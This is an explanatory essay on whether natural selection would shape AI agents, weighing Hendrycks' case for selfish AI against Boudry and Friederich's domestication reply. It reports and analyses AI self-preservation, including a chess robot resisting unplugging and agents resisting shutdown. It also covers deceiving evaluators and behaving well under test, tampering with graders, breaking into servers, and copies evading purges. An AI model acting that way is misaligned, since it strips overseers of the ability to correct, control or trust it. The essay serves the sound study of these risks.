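# Would Natural Selection Act on Machines with Minds and Goals of Their Own?

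## What natural selection needs, and what a mind adds

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when inherited differences affect how many copies or offspring each variant leaves. Charles Darwin described it in plants and animals, but the definition isn't limited to them. Artificial agents (AI systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision) also exist in many copies, differ from one version to the next, and use computing power and money that other agents could have used. Would natural selection act on them, and would it matter if they had something like human minds, with beliefs, wants and settled goals?

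### Butler's letter

The question is older than the computer. The English writer Samuel Butler got a copy of *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand. The historical chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that he first argued over it in an anonymous dialogue in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in 1862. On 13 June 1863 the paper published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

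Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life with its own lines of descent. The lever stood at the root, and the pocket watch descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Usefulness to people, he suggested, did for machines what natural selection did for animals and plants. He expected the machines to overtake humanity and, for most of the letter, he expected this to go rather well. The superior machines would know no jealousy, avarice or ambition. More to the point, they would need people to build their young, feed them and repair them, so it was "reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly", much as people treat horses and dogs. Then in the last lines he called for the immediate destruction of every machine on earth. (Butler was a satirist, and how much of this he meant is hard to say.)

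The kindness argument holds only while machines depend on people. Butler saw that this dependence would end once machines could reproduce without people, and he thought people would be keen to give them that ability. Needing human labour also gives machines a reason to keep people alive and working, but that does not require kindness. Lo and Zhao (2026) make the evolutionary version of this objection in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*: a line of AI systems may live off human resources and still gain nothing over its rivals by being good to people. In their model, behaviour that benefits humans can spread when people direct their support to the systems that helped them, but only while those systems still need it.

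Butler's letter thus contains two situations, called here the breeder scenario and the ecosystem scenario. In a breeder scenario, people decide which systems to copy. In an ecosystem scenario, systems spread by their own success, without anyone deciding which to copy.

### The conditions

The standard statement of what selection requires comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, and he later reworded them. In the later form they are roughly these:

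1. Variation: members of a population differ in some trait.
2. Heredity: offspring tend to resemble their parents in that trait.
3. Differential fitness: the variants leave different numbers of offspring.

Fitness here means only how many copies or descendants a variant leaves in its environment. The rewording fixed a flaw in the 1970 version, which required fitness itself to be heritable. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) uses a simple case to show that this requirement is too strong. If tall individuals have more children this generation and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many children they have. The trait has to be heritable and associated with reproductive success.

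Lewontin pointed out that the three conditions don't require any particular mechanism of inheritance, genetic or otherwise, and he counted cultural transmission as sufficient. An AI system can inherit traits through its weights (the numbers it learns in training), code, prompts, training data or design.

Natural selection doesn't require life either. Lewontin described experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who put strands of RNA in a test tube with the raw materials and the enzyme for copying them. Copying errors produced variants, some variants copied faster, and those came to make up most of the mixture. Nobody supposes that RNA is conscious, but selection still acted on it. Selection also doesn't require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can eat, the one that divides faster will still become a larger share of the population.

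Godfrey-Smith adds some clarifications that matter more for machines than for most organisms:

- Variation need not be random. Engineers (or AI systems) who design each new version on purpose still supply variation for selection to act on, though selection then explains less of the result.
- The line between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance in biology. A breeder scenario is still selection, with human preferences as a large part of the environment.
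- Copying need not be exact. Parents and offspring only have to resemble each other more than random members of different generations do.
- Speed counts. If every agent leaves exactly two successors, but type A does so after one day and type B after two, then A doubles daily while B grows by a factor of about 1.41, and A takes over.

He also considers pure culling, where one type dies off faster than another and neither reproduces. He regards it as part of selection but not enough on its own. A company that retires its worst models and copies none of the others has changed its mix of models without completing a round of selection.

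### A worked example

Suppose that 90 of 100 agents are restrained, and each leaves one copy of itself in the next generation. The other ten are grasping, meaning that they take more computing time than they need, and this lets each of them leave 1.5 copies on average. The copies behave like their originals. After one generation there are 90 restrained agents and 15 grasping ones, so the grasping share has risen from 10% to 15/105, or 14.3%.

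| Generation | Restrained agents | Grasping agents | Grasping share | Restrained agents if only 100 places exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 90 |
| 1 | 90 | 15 | 14.3% | 85.7 |
| 2 | 90 | 22.5 | 20% | 80 |
| 5 | 90 | 75.9 | 45.8% | 54.2 |
| 10 | 90 | 576.7 | 86.5% | 13.5 |

The last column shows the effect of competition for resources. With unlimited room, there are as many restrained agents after ten generations as at the start, though they have become a minority. If the number of places is fixed, the same difference in copying rates reduces their number from 90 to about 13 or 14, although their share of the population is the same in both cases.

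George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, found a general equation for changes of this kind. His first article on it dealt with genes, but he introduced it, as *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) notes, as an application of a mathematical treatment of "selection in general". Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in this form:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

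Here z is the trait, scored 1 for a grasping agent and 0 for a restrained one, so its average is the share of grasping agents. Relative fitness, w, is an agent's number of copies divided by the population's average. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of the two, which measures how far high values of w go together with high values of z. So selection makes a trait more common to the extent that agents with the trait leave more copies than average.

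In the first step, the average number of copies is 1.05, so each grasping agent has a relative fitness of 1.5/1.05, or 1.429. The covariance is the average of wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. That gives 0.1 × 1.429 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.043, which is the rise from 10% to 14.3%.

Price also showed that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness on the trait. Variance is low when almost everyone is restrained or almost everyone is grasping, and greatest when the population is evenly split. This is why the change in the table starts slowly, moves by about ten percentage points a generation around the middle, and then slows.

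The transmission term, E(w Δz), covers differences between parents and their copies, and is zero in the example. If developers instead correct five of the fifteen grasping copies before release, 10 of the 105 agents are grasping, or 9.5%, down slightly from 10%. The selection term is still +0.043, but the transmission term is now −0.048. People who control the copying can therefore offset selection without removing it, provided they keep correcting enough copies in every generation.

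The equation is true by definition, and some critics think this makes it empty. Gardner reports that they compare it to a footballer saying his team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". He replies that someone who has never seen football needs to know exactly that. The equation cannot show that grasping agents will spread, because the figure of 1.5 is invented. If operators dislike grasping agents and let them leave only 0.5 copies each, the agents' share falls to 5.3% in one generation. The equation does show which fact to look for, which is whether the trait goes with more copies or fewer.

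### What a mind adds

Nothing so far required the agents to have minds, and minds alone would not have been enough. A hundred conscious, ambitious machines with identical characters would not be evolving if no one ever copied them. This is why the formal work on AI evolution leaves out intentions. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the Price equation and then models programs that write their successors, treating the successors as a mechanical product of the program and the computer. Lo and Zhao likewise assume no wish to reproduce.

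A mental state can be a trait, such as a readiness to ask for more resources, a dislike of being shut down, or loyalty to a user. If copies inherit the trait and it changes how many further copies there are, selection acts on it. Any felt experience that comes with the state matters to selection only if it changes behaviour. A sincerely helpful agent and one that is pretending therefore have the same fitness as long as they behave alike wherever it affects copying, and selection cannot favour one over the other.

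Animals show how selection can produce motives. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) uses Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selectors" for inner mechanisms that stand in for selection. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry because its ancestors avoided being killed by likely poisons by rejecting them on taste. Over time, such mechanisms form a system of values that imperfectly promotes survival and reproduction. Heylighen infers that large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, have no drive to survive or reproduce, because they did not have to keep themselves alive and their goals come from the user's prompt.

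This is plausible as a claim about origins but weaker as a forecast. Heylighen also holds that language models absorb human values from human writing, and the desire to stay alive is common in that writing. An agent might act on that pattern without having any drive of its own, and if doing so led to more copies of the agent, selection could act on the behavior.

Minds also add foresight. Unlike RNA, an agent that understands its situation can notice that it is under selection. It can work out what gets agents copied and do more of it, try to win over the people who choose which agents to copy, or choose what its successors will be like. It might even try to stop its descendants from changing. Minds are also part of the environment that does the selecting. Godfrey-Smith remarks that preference and choice are a key cause in many cases of "natural" selection, whether or not humans are involved.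 AI agents that choose which other agents to hire or trust would do some of the selecting.

In everyday use, the word "selfish" describes a motive. In biology, it describes a tendency to increase one's own copies at others' expense, whatever the motive or lack of one. Biologists likewise define altruism by its reproductive effect, and Gardner describes it this way, as an individual giving up some of its own reproductive success and so raising that of others.

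Biological selfishness and selfish motives can each occur without the other. A chatbot that displaces more candid rivals by flattering its users is biologically selfish even if it wants nothing. If an agent wants above all to be copied and tells its operators so, and they then delete it, it has selfish motives but very low fitness. Under kin selection, helping others at the expense of one's own survival or reproduction can spread if the help goes to relatives who carry the same trait. An agent that shuts itself down to free memory for fifty copies of itself has made a sacrifice, but the disposition to do so may spread very well. Dan Hendrycks argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems. His claim should first be tested in the biological sense, and claims about greed or malice need further evidence about what goes on inside the system.

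### Two routes to self-preservation

Selection is one reason a machine might try to keep itself running. Suppose some agents escape deletion slightly more often than others, perhaps just because of a bug. They last longer and leave more copies, the copies inherit the trait, and eventually most agents have it, even if none of them has ever thought about survival.

The other answer doesn't require a population. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many good games of chess as possible. The robot predicts the results of its options and ranks futures in which it is unplugged low, because it wins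 no more games in them. It therefore adopts preventing the unplugging as a subgoal, even though its goal doesn't mention survival. The goal also gives it no reason to avoid harming the person who reaches for the plug. By the same reasoning, the robot would seek money and computing power, and would resist an engineer who tried to make it care about checkers as well, since it would then play less chess.

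The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which is that agents with very different goals would seek survival and resources because these help with almost any goal. The thesis applies even to a single agent with no ancestors, in its first hour of operation. But the agent must be able to plan, know it can be switched off, and have no competing goal strong enough to stop it from seeking survival and resources.

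Selection and reasoning also produce different results. Selection favours traits that leave more copies, even when those traits harm the individual. The chess robot values its own survival only as a means to its goal, so it should accept replacement by a better player if it trusts that player to pursue the same goal. Omohundro expects such systems to copy themselves and scatter the copies as insurance against damage, so a reasoning agent could create the population on which selection then acts. However, an agent copying itself to protect its goal would presumably do so carefully, so the copies would vary little at first.

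Philosophers have challenged instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that are often made together. The weakest is that power would help agents reach a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that a wide range of agents will pursue power. The strongest, on which the argument for catastrophe depends, is that they will pursue it to the point of permanently and catastrophically disempowering humanity. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. He finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish the strongest claim.

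Part of Thorstad's case is less convincing. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living human tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right moral reasons. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what agents do when pursuing a target. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents put much of their activity into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in breaking into another company's servers. This behaviour falls far short of disempowering humanity, so it doesn't refute Thorstad's main point.

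Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He considers an agent whose final goals are drawn at random and who always takes the option with the best expected result, judged by those goals. Under those assumptions, he shows that power is a convergent goal in a precise sense. He also proves that if one path keeps outcomes A and B open and another keeps C and D open, no one can say which position is more powerful without knowing which outcomes the agent cares about. Many real choices may be like this, which would limit what the thesis can predict. It predicts more for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power.

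Heylighen rejects the thesis outright, arguing that no physical computer could calculate a realistic utility function, which would score every possible outcome. This seems hasty, because an agent does not need to score every outcome to notice that it cannot finish a task while switched off.

A safeguard against one route can fail against the other. Preventing agents from copying themselves, for example, does nothing about a single agent that reasons like the chess robot. Thorstad's answer, that agents with several values will not sacrifice all of them for power, is a good reply about any given agent but a weaker one about a population over time. The restrained agents in the worked example could have been restrained because of their scruples. If those scruples lead to fewer copies, the agents' share of the population shrinks, however sincerely each of them holds to its scruples.

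### Fittest and best

In "survival of the fittest", a phrase that Herbert Spencer coined and Darwin later adopted, the fittest are the variants that leave the most copies in a given environment, whatever their other qualities. A change in the environment can therefore make one variant fitter than another even if neither variant changes. In Spiegelman's test tubes, ordinary RNA and one mutant both doubled every minute. When the mixture contained a chemical that inhibits copying, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary strand every 4.1.

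Selection tends to raise average fitness, which may explain the impression of progress. The biologist R. A. Fisher proved that, without mutation, average fitness never falls from one generation to the next. In the worked example, it rises from 1.05 copies per agent to 1.071 after one round. The agents are copied more on average, but they have not become wiser or more useful to anyone. Even when people choose which systems to copy, they may not select for ability alone. In Harris's model, if deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's reproductive success on top of its real ability, evolution favours both ability and deception.

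Lewontin gave harsher examples from biology. He counted cancer as natural selection among the cells of a body, in which fast-dividing cells crowd out normal ones. He also described gene variants in house mice that spread because they get into more than their share of a male's successful sperm, even though males with two copies are sterile. In a small population, such a variant can have the higher fitness until it reaches every animal, and then the population dies out.

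What selection favours does not settle what anyone should want. David Hume made the general point that a statement of what is the case does not, by itself, yield a statement of what ought to be. If machines came to outnumber or displace people because they left more copies, someone might still argue that this was a good outcome, perhaps because the machines' lives went better than human lives do. That argument would have to rest on the quality of those lives, and the number of copies is no evidence of it. Being favoured by selection does not make a trait worse, either. Kin selection, for example, spreads some kinds of self-sacrifice.

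## The argument that competition will make machines selfish, and the domestication reply

People fear death and compete for status because their ancestors outlived and outbred their rivals. Machines have no such ancestors, which reassures some scientists. They argue that natural selection gave humans their appetite for dominance but will not produce AI systems, so even a machine far cleverer than any person would have no urge to rule. In their view, anyone who expects such an urge is reading human nature into the machine. Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, attribute this argument to a 2019 essay by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued along similar lines, and Heylighen makes the related claim that language models lack a drive to survive.

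Omohundro's chess robot is one answer, since it would stop anyone from unplugging it even though it has no evolutionary history. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives a different answer, denying that AI systems will escape natural selection.

### From competition to selfishness

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. If both claims hold, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He writes for a general audience, relies mostly on examples, and hedges often. In a set of lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) is blunter and calls some misalignment inevitable.

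He starts from Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection and thinks AI development meets them easily. Systems vary, because armies, companies and private users want different things. They inherit traits, because developers modify old versions, new models learn from earlier ones, and even a model trained from scratch reuses the architecture and data that worked before. They differ in fitness, because people copy, imitate and buy some systems more than others. He cites web browsers as a precedent. Chrome attracted users with new features while Internet Explorer lost users, and Microsoft eventually moved to Edge, which shares its underlying technology with Chrome.

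Browsers evolved in this sense, and none became dangerous. Hendrycks accepts this and notes that many things that evolve are not agents, like car designs, or cannot exist without people, like political parties. He worries about selection among systems that can plan and act.

Accuracy and low cost would help such systems spread, but less welcome traits might too. Suppose two agents do a job equally well. The operator can switch one off without disruption, but the other runs so much of the daily business that stopping it would disrupt the work. If the operator comes to doubt both, the second agent is more likely to survive, whether or not it planned this. And where users can't tell whether a system is useful or only appears to be, appearing useful is enough to help it spread.

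The same reasoning applies to rules. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent not to get caught, the rival's agent has every option the law-abiding agent has, plus illegal ones it can hide. It may seldom use them, but it will do better than the other whenever a hidden offence is profitable.

Whether selection favours hidden offences depends on how often people notice them. Suppose, using invented figures, that an offence gains an agent 0.2 extra copies if nobody notices and loses it one copy if somebody does. If the probability of detection is *p*, the expected gain is 0.2(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 0.2 − 1.2*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below one in six. Above that rate, selection removes the offenders. Much of the later debate is in effect about how large *p* is and whether it falls as the agents become cleverer.

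Hendrycks expects competition to weaken human oversight. Supervisors check an agent's work carefully at first, but stop after months without an error, because checking costs money and rivals have stopped doing it. Armies face stronger pressure to take risks. In his example, commanders who believe that autonomous weapons carry a 10% chance of losing control, and that refusing them means certain defeat, may well accept the risk.

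His historical evidence is the path from Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, to today's language models. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself. Language models acquired abilities that their makers had not predicted, and users talked early versions of ChatGPT into giving instructions for bombs. Developers repeatedly chose performance over transparency, which is decent evidence that the market will give up a safety property for performance, but not that selfish systems beat docile ones. Language models also take instructions from ordinary people far better than Deep Blue did.

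Another problem is that Hendrycks uses "selfish" in the biological sense but stretches it a long way. He counts an AI system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people without work, if it helps engineers build better models that happen to be harder to understand, or if it imitates a dead relative and the family becomes unwilling to delete it. A system that is altruistic towards other AI systems but not towards humans also counts. This definition is so broad that a power loom would nearly meet it, which makes selfish AI almost certain. Catastrophe requires a narrower kind of selfishness, in which agents work against people across many situations and people cannot correct them.

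Hendrycks makes an evolutionary argument for dangerous motives with an idea he calls fitness convergence. If AI systems can edit their own values, some may come to value their own propagation directly. Those would spread at the expense of systems that also care about beauty, friendship or their users, until no other values remained. The argument assumes that systems can rewrite their values freely and that nobody removes those that do. It differs from the older picture of a machine obsessed with an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips. Hendrycks thinks such a machine would do badly against rivals without the obsession.

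### Why kindness to humans would not follow

Natural selection has produced plenty of altruism, so the argument needs a reason why selection would not produce AI systems that are kind to people. Hendrycks argues that the usual mechanisms (kin selection, reciprocity and competition between groups) would make AI systems altruistic toward each other but not toward humans, who share little inherited information with them and would eventually have little to offer.

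The remaining possible safeguard is morality, since very intelligent agents might work out that harming people is wrong. He says this would protect people only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths are good for humans when AI systems apply them, and systems that know them act on them. He doubts all three. A machine that adopted utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total wellbeing, might conclude that digital minds use space and energy more efficiently than people do. A machine that followed Kant might refrain from killing or lying to people but otherwise take no interest in how they fare.

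Breeding is absent from this list, even though it has made several species gentle towards a species that is not their kin. Hendrycks discusses it in an appendix, where he says that people choose which systems to copy, but competition largely dictates their choice. A company that leaves selfishness in its agents may outcompete one that breeds it out. By the time a bad trait shows, customers may depend on the system too heavily for it to be withdrawn. And an agent that understands its situation can behave well during tests, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. He concludes that separating artificial from natural selection isn't productive, and cites Godfrey-Smith in support.

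### Cowen's request for a model

In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen criticized Hendrycks for putting the probability of doom above 80% without publishing a model to support it. He asked why Hendrycks hadn't built one, since evolutionary biology and economics are both full of models.

Cowen wanted to add two considerations. The first is that people will, at least for a while, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them. He doubted that most people want ruthless assistants, since he doesn't hire ruthless employees himself. The second is that people can write contracts. Economists have studied how an owner can get good work from someone whose effort the owner can't see, usually by tying pay to results. In theory, a worker who doesn't mind risk can take on the whole gain or loss, and then has every reason to do the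 job properly. A worker who dislikes risk will shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work.

The complaint about the missing model is fair. Verbal arguments can show that a selfish trait could spread, but they can't show whether it would overcome the opposing pressures, and a figure above 80% depends on that. Lo and Zhao's later model includes something close to Cowen's first idea. But Cowen's two suggestions are less reassuring than he makes them sound. An agent can please its users by only seeming useful. Contracts that pay by results work if the owner can measure the results and the agent cares about the pay, and neither is obvious for a machine that knows more than its owner.

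### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich, both philosophers, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They deny that much follows from it.

Their tool comes from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He represents each evolving population as a point in a space with several axes. These include how faithfully parents' traits are copied, how smooth the fitness landscape is (whether small changes in a trait bring small changes in success), and how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck. Populations of animals and plants mostly lie near one corner of this space, where copying is accurate but not perfect and variation is abundant. Empires and most computer viruses lie further out, because empires grow at different rates without clearly having offspring and most computer viruses reproduce without any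 source of variation.

AI development differs from animal evolution in several ways. Animals inherit from one or two parents, so their lines of descent branch like a tree, but AI developers borrow from competitors and old projects, so lines of descent also merge. A new model may also be a wholesale redesign, while a new generation of finches is only a slight variation on the last. Most importantly, people with some foresight direct the process. They guide which variants arise, since engineers partly know what a change will do. They also guide which variants survive, and Boudry and Friederich think this control over survival matters more.

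Direction makes evolution less Darwinian, even when Lewontin's conditions still hold, because it changes how we can best predict which traits will spread. In blind selection, a trait's spread depends only on its effects on survival and reproduction in that environment, so a biologist can predict a good deal by asking what would help the organism to spread. Once a breeder decides who reproduces, it is more useful to ask what the breeder wants. For example, cocker spaniels have floppy ears because people like floppy ears, and it adds nothing to that explanation to say that the spaniels' genes manipulate people into copying them by producing such ears.

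On this basis the philosophers accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI development involves selection in the minimal sense, which includes breeding, but then predicts selfishness, which is typical of blind selection. They are largely right, and their objection weakens the inference from Lewontin's conditions to selfish machines. It weakens his claim about constrained breeders less, because that claim is about limits on what the people doing the selecting can choose.

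Being less Darwinian also doesn't make a process slower or safer. Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection weakens as developers share improvements across lineages. A 2026 paper on evolvable AI draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. According to Stuff, the paper compares AI to organisms that take up genes from others without having to wait for the right mutation, and suggests that a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and then find code that provides them. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a population can be a poor textbook case of natural selection and still change very fast in a direction nobody likes.

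### Dogs, airlines and reactors

In biology, a population is domesticated to the extent that people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich's main example is dogs. People bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding. Variation, heredity and differences in fitness were all present, but these dogs became the opposite of selfish.

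They think today's AI systems are in a similar position. Developers decided what to build and release, and had reason to discard systems that seemed deceitful or hungry for power. GPT-5 did not emerge from competition in the wild among slightly different copies that GPT-4 made of itself.

The philosophers acknowledge that domesticated machines could still be dangerous. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to kill efficiently while keeping full control of their reproduction. Such a weapon would cause harm without being selfish, because it would be doing exactly what its breeder wanted. Whether machines will evolve selfish drives is therefore a separate question from whether evolving machines will hurt anyone.

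Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an agent could hide its selfishness from the breeder. They reply that deception can't explain where selfish aims come from, because an agent with a reason to hide such aims must already have them. That is correct, but the aims could come from somewhere else, such as a flaw in training, and deception could then protect them from removal. Boudry and Friederich add that a properly Darwinian story would need deceivers to become a little more selfish in each generation without the designers ever noticing and responding, and they know of no good reason to expect that. They set aside catastrophes without this gradual build-up as not Darwinian, though they admit that this would be a small consolation to the victims.

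Market competition need not select for dangerous designs, provided that buyers, regulators and courts punish danger. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some early critics expected competition to erode its standards.

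Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two weaknesses in the comparison. General-purpose AI is harder to regulate than a reactor because it can go wrong in far more ways, and it is opaque even to its makers. They answer that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, though some experiments went badly, as when potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

The Volkswagen case shows another weakness in the comparison. When an aircraft crashes, the airline's own customers die and everyone hears about it, whereas the diesel fumes harmed the public in general and the cars passed their tests. Airlines show what competition does when the buyer bears the harm and can see it. Some AI systems are probably like aircraft and others more like the diesels, so the aviation record is a poor guide to the whole field.

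The philosophers agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems reproduced without human supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations, selection would probably produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They also agree that this would be a grave danger. They borrow an illustration from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners build the next generation. They disagree with Hendrycks about how close the world is to such conditions.

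### Evolvable AI

In 2026 two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, took up that question in *Evolvable AI*. They define their subject as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think such systems may soon emerge from current trends. They coined the terms "breeder scenario" and "ecosystem scenario".

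The authors believe that other researchers pay too much attention to the moment when AI matches human intelligence. They suggest that the more critical threshold may be the point at which systems become complex enough to keep evolving greater complexity. Viruses and bacteria are dangerous without being intelligent, and evolving software might be too. The authors argue that some current methods are moving towards an ecosystem scenario, citing mainly the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code. Boudry replies that humans still set the benchmarks that decide which of its versions survive, unlike in Tierra, a digital world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory.

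The paper and Boudry's comment on it, *Domesticated, not feral*, both appeared in the journal PNAS. The blogger prior probability, in *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, dates the paper to 20 April 2026 and the comment to 2 July. Boudry had already made his case at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and the comment condenses it. The authors wrote a short reply, which Boudry answered in *What Does AI Want?*

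### Whether breeders can keep control

The paper's main objection is that the comparison with farm animals is misleading. Farmers select for thick fleece, sweet beets or rich milk, none of which helps an animal or plant escape human control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and humans can control other species only because their own cognitive ability is superior. Each successful round of breeding therefore reduces the advantage that lets humans control the breeding.

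Boudry answers with the example of chess engines. Programmers have selected them for strength for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster, but they are no harder to control than they ever were. A wish to dominate doesn't come with intelligence; someone has to program it, or thousands of generations of blind selection have to produce it.

This shows that skill alone doesn't create ambition. But a chess engine knows only about chess, and the argument about selfish machines concerns systems that understand computers, tests and people. In the earlier example, misconduct spread only when people caught fewer than one case in six. Getting better at chess wouldn't change how many cases people catch, but getting better at predicting what an inspector will check could reduce it, even in an agent with no interest in ruling anyone. The argument is stronger here, though it needs evidence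 that detection gets worse as systems improve, because people are also building better detectors.

The next objection is that models can have many breeders. Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can then copy and alter. According to this objection, when users, hobbyists and competitors all shape which versions spread, the situation looks more like ecology than husbandry. Selection also happens in stages. A company may select for docility, then a platform for whatever keeps people watching, and criminals for skill at attack.

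Boudry replies that farming always worked this way. Thousands of people, often without thinking about it, made the choices that produced medieval crops and dog breeds. Many breeders with different tastes would pull AI systems in different directions, making a single selfish type less likely. If someone breeds an addictive chatbot, that is an old kind of harm caused by people, like a cigarette designed for maximum appeal.

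He's right that having many breeders is not the same as having none, but his answer mostly concerns whether to call the result blind evolution. Medieval farmers had different tastes in dogs, while many companies want the same thing from software, for people to keep using it. If thousands of selectors independently reward engagement, their choices could add up to a strong and uniform pressure that none of them intended. Researchers could measure whether selectors do reward the same traits.

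The authors say that AI systems already show skill at deception and have hidden triggers that persist through ordinary safety training. Boudry considers this premature. Language models learned from human writing, so they lie when a scenario calls for it, just as they declare love in a romance. When developers find such behaviour, they retrain the model. He cites a post in which Will Rinehart argues that models have been scoring better on alignment tests over time, and that competition has encouraged developers to build better alignment tools.

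In his later essay, Boudry goes further, arguing that a deployed language model has nothing at stake in deceiving anyone, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it does. By contrast, the false eyes on a moth's wings affect how many copies of its genes it leaves, even though the moth doesn't know what it is doing.

If that were true, selection could not favour deceptive models, but it is doubtful as a general claim. A model that flatters its users and hides its mistakes may win more customers, and developers may then reuse its design and training data. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that selection acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and not on whole systems struggling to survive. But AI systems inherit their traits through these components, so selection on them would be enough. Boudry also says that market pressure has made AI systems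 sycophantic, which he counts as a sign of domestication. Hendrycks had listed sycophancy as one way of appearing useful without being useful. Dogs are also selected for pleasing people, but people do not rely on dogs for accurate information, as they do on AI systems.

This dispute rests on a disagreement about goals. Boudry distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which are persistent and tied to a sense of self, from the narrow targets of programs. He says a language model left alone will sit there until the end of time. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that companies now run agents, and that OpenAI's agents had recently broken into another company's servers. The break-in counts against the view that programmed targets stay narrow in practice, but it isn't feral evolution, which would require agents to keep copying themselves with inherited differences. People could lose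 control over what a system does without losing control over its reproduction, although the first could lead to the second.

The reply to the comment added that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, because nobody will understand what goes on inside them. Boudry accepts this and repeats that dog breeders were just as ignorant, but a dog does not know the standards its breeder judges it by.

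### If some systems escape

The PNAS paper predicts that once control of evolving AI fails, incomplete attempts to remove it will favour whatever evades removal. Antibiotics have a similar effect when they kill most of the bacteria in a patient, because the survivors tend to be those that resist the drug.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a million unwanted copies of an AI system are running, and ten of them are good at hiding. Each purge deletes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hiders, and the survivors then multiply until there are a million again.

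| Purge | Share of hiders before | Copies left afterwards | Share of hiders afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 1,005 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 3,483 | 71.4% |
| 3 | 71.4% | about 357,000 | 99.9% |

The first purge seems very successful, but by the third, the same method leaves more than a third of the population running. The example assumes that copies inherit the hiding trait, that the trait has no disadvantages, and that defenders never change their method.

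Boudry attacks the last assumption. He agrees with the comparison to antibiotics and thinks it plausible that some AI systems are bound to go feral eventually, by accident or on purpose. But he expects an arms race to follow, not the end of humanity. For decades, hackers have been releasing computer viruses, some of which alter their own code to avoid detection, and defenders have always caught up long before every computer was infected. In nature, too, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely wipe out their prey. Only an AI system that improved itself too fast for anyone to respond could win permanently, and he finds this very implausible.

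The malware record shows that defenders can adapt, but it is a weak test of the authors' fear. As Boudry's earlier paper points out, most computer viruses have no source of variation. Human hackers did most of the innovating, so defenders were up against the hackers' ingenuity and working hours. The record shows little about how defenders would fare against software that varied and improved without hackers.

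The comparison with parasites also depends on what the machines need. A parasite that kills every host has nowhere to live. An AI system that competes with people for electricity and computing power, and no longer needs them to maintain either, is more like the invasive species Hendrycks describes. Boudry notes that early humans, who helped exterminate many of the large mammals they hunted, are an exception to his own rule. He replies that the mammals had no clever allies, while people would have tame AI systems to hunt down the feral ones. This is sensible, but the defence depends on the tame systems staying loyal.

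Another of Boudry's readers pointed out that feral dogs differ from wolves because they descend from tame animals and keep many of their traits. They wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. AI systems that escaped would likewise descend from docile ones. How much this helps depends on how many generations pass before anyone catches them, and software generations can be short.

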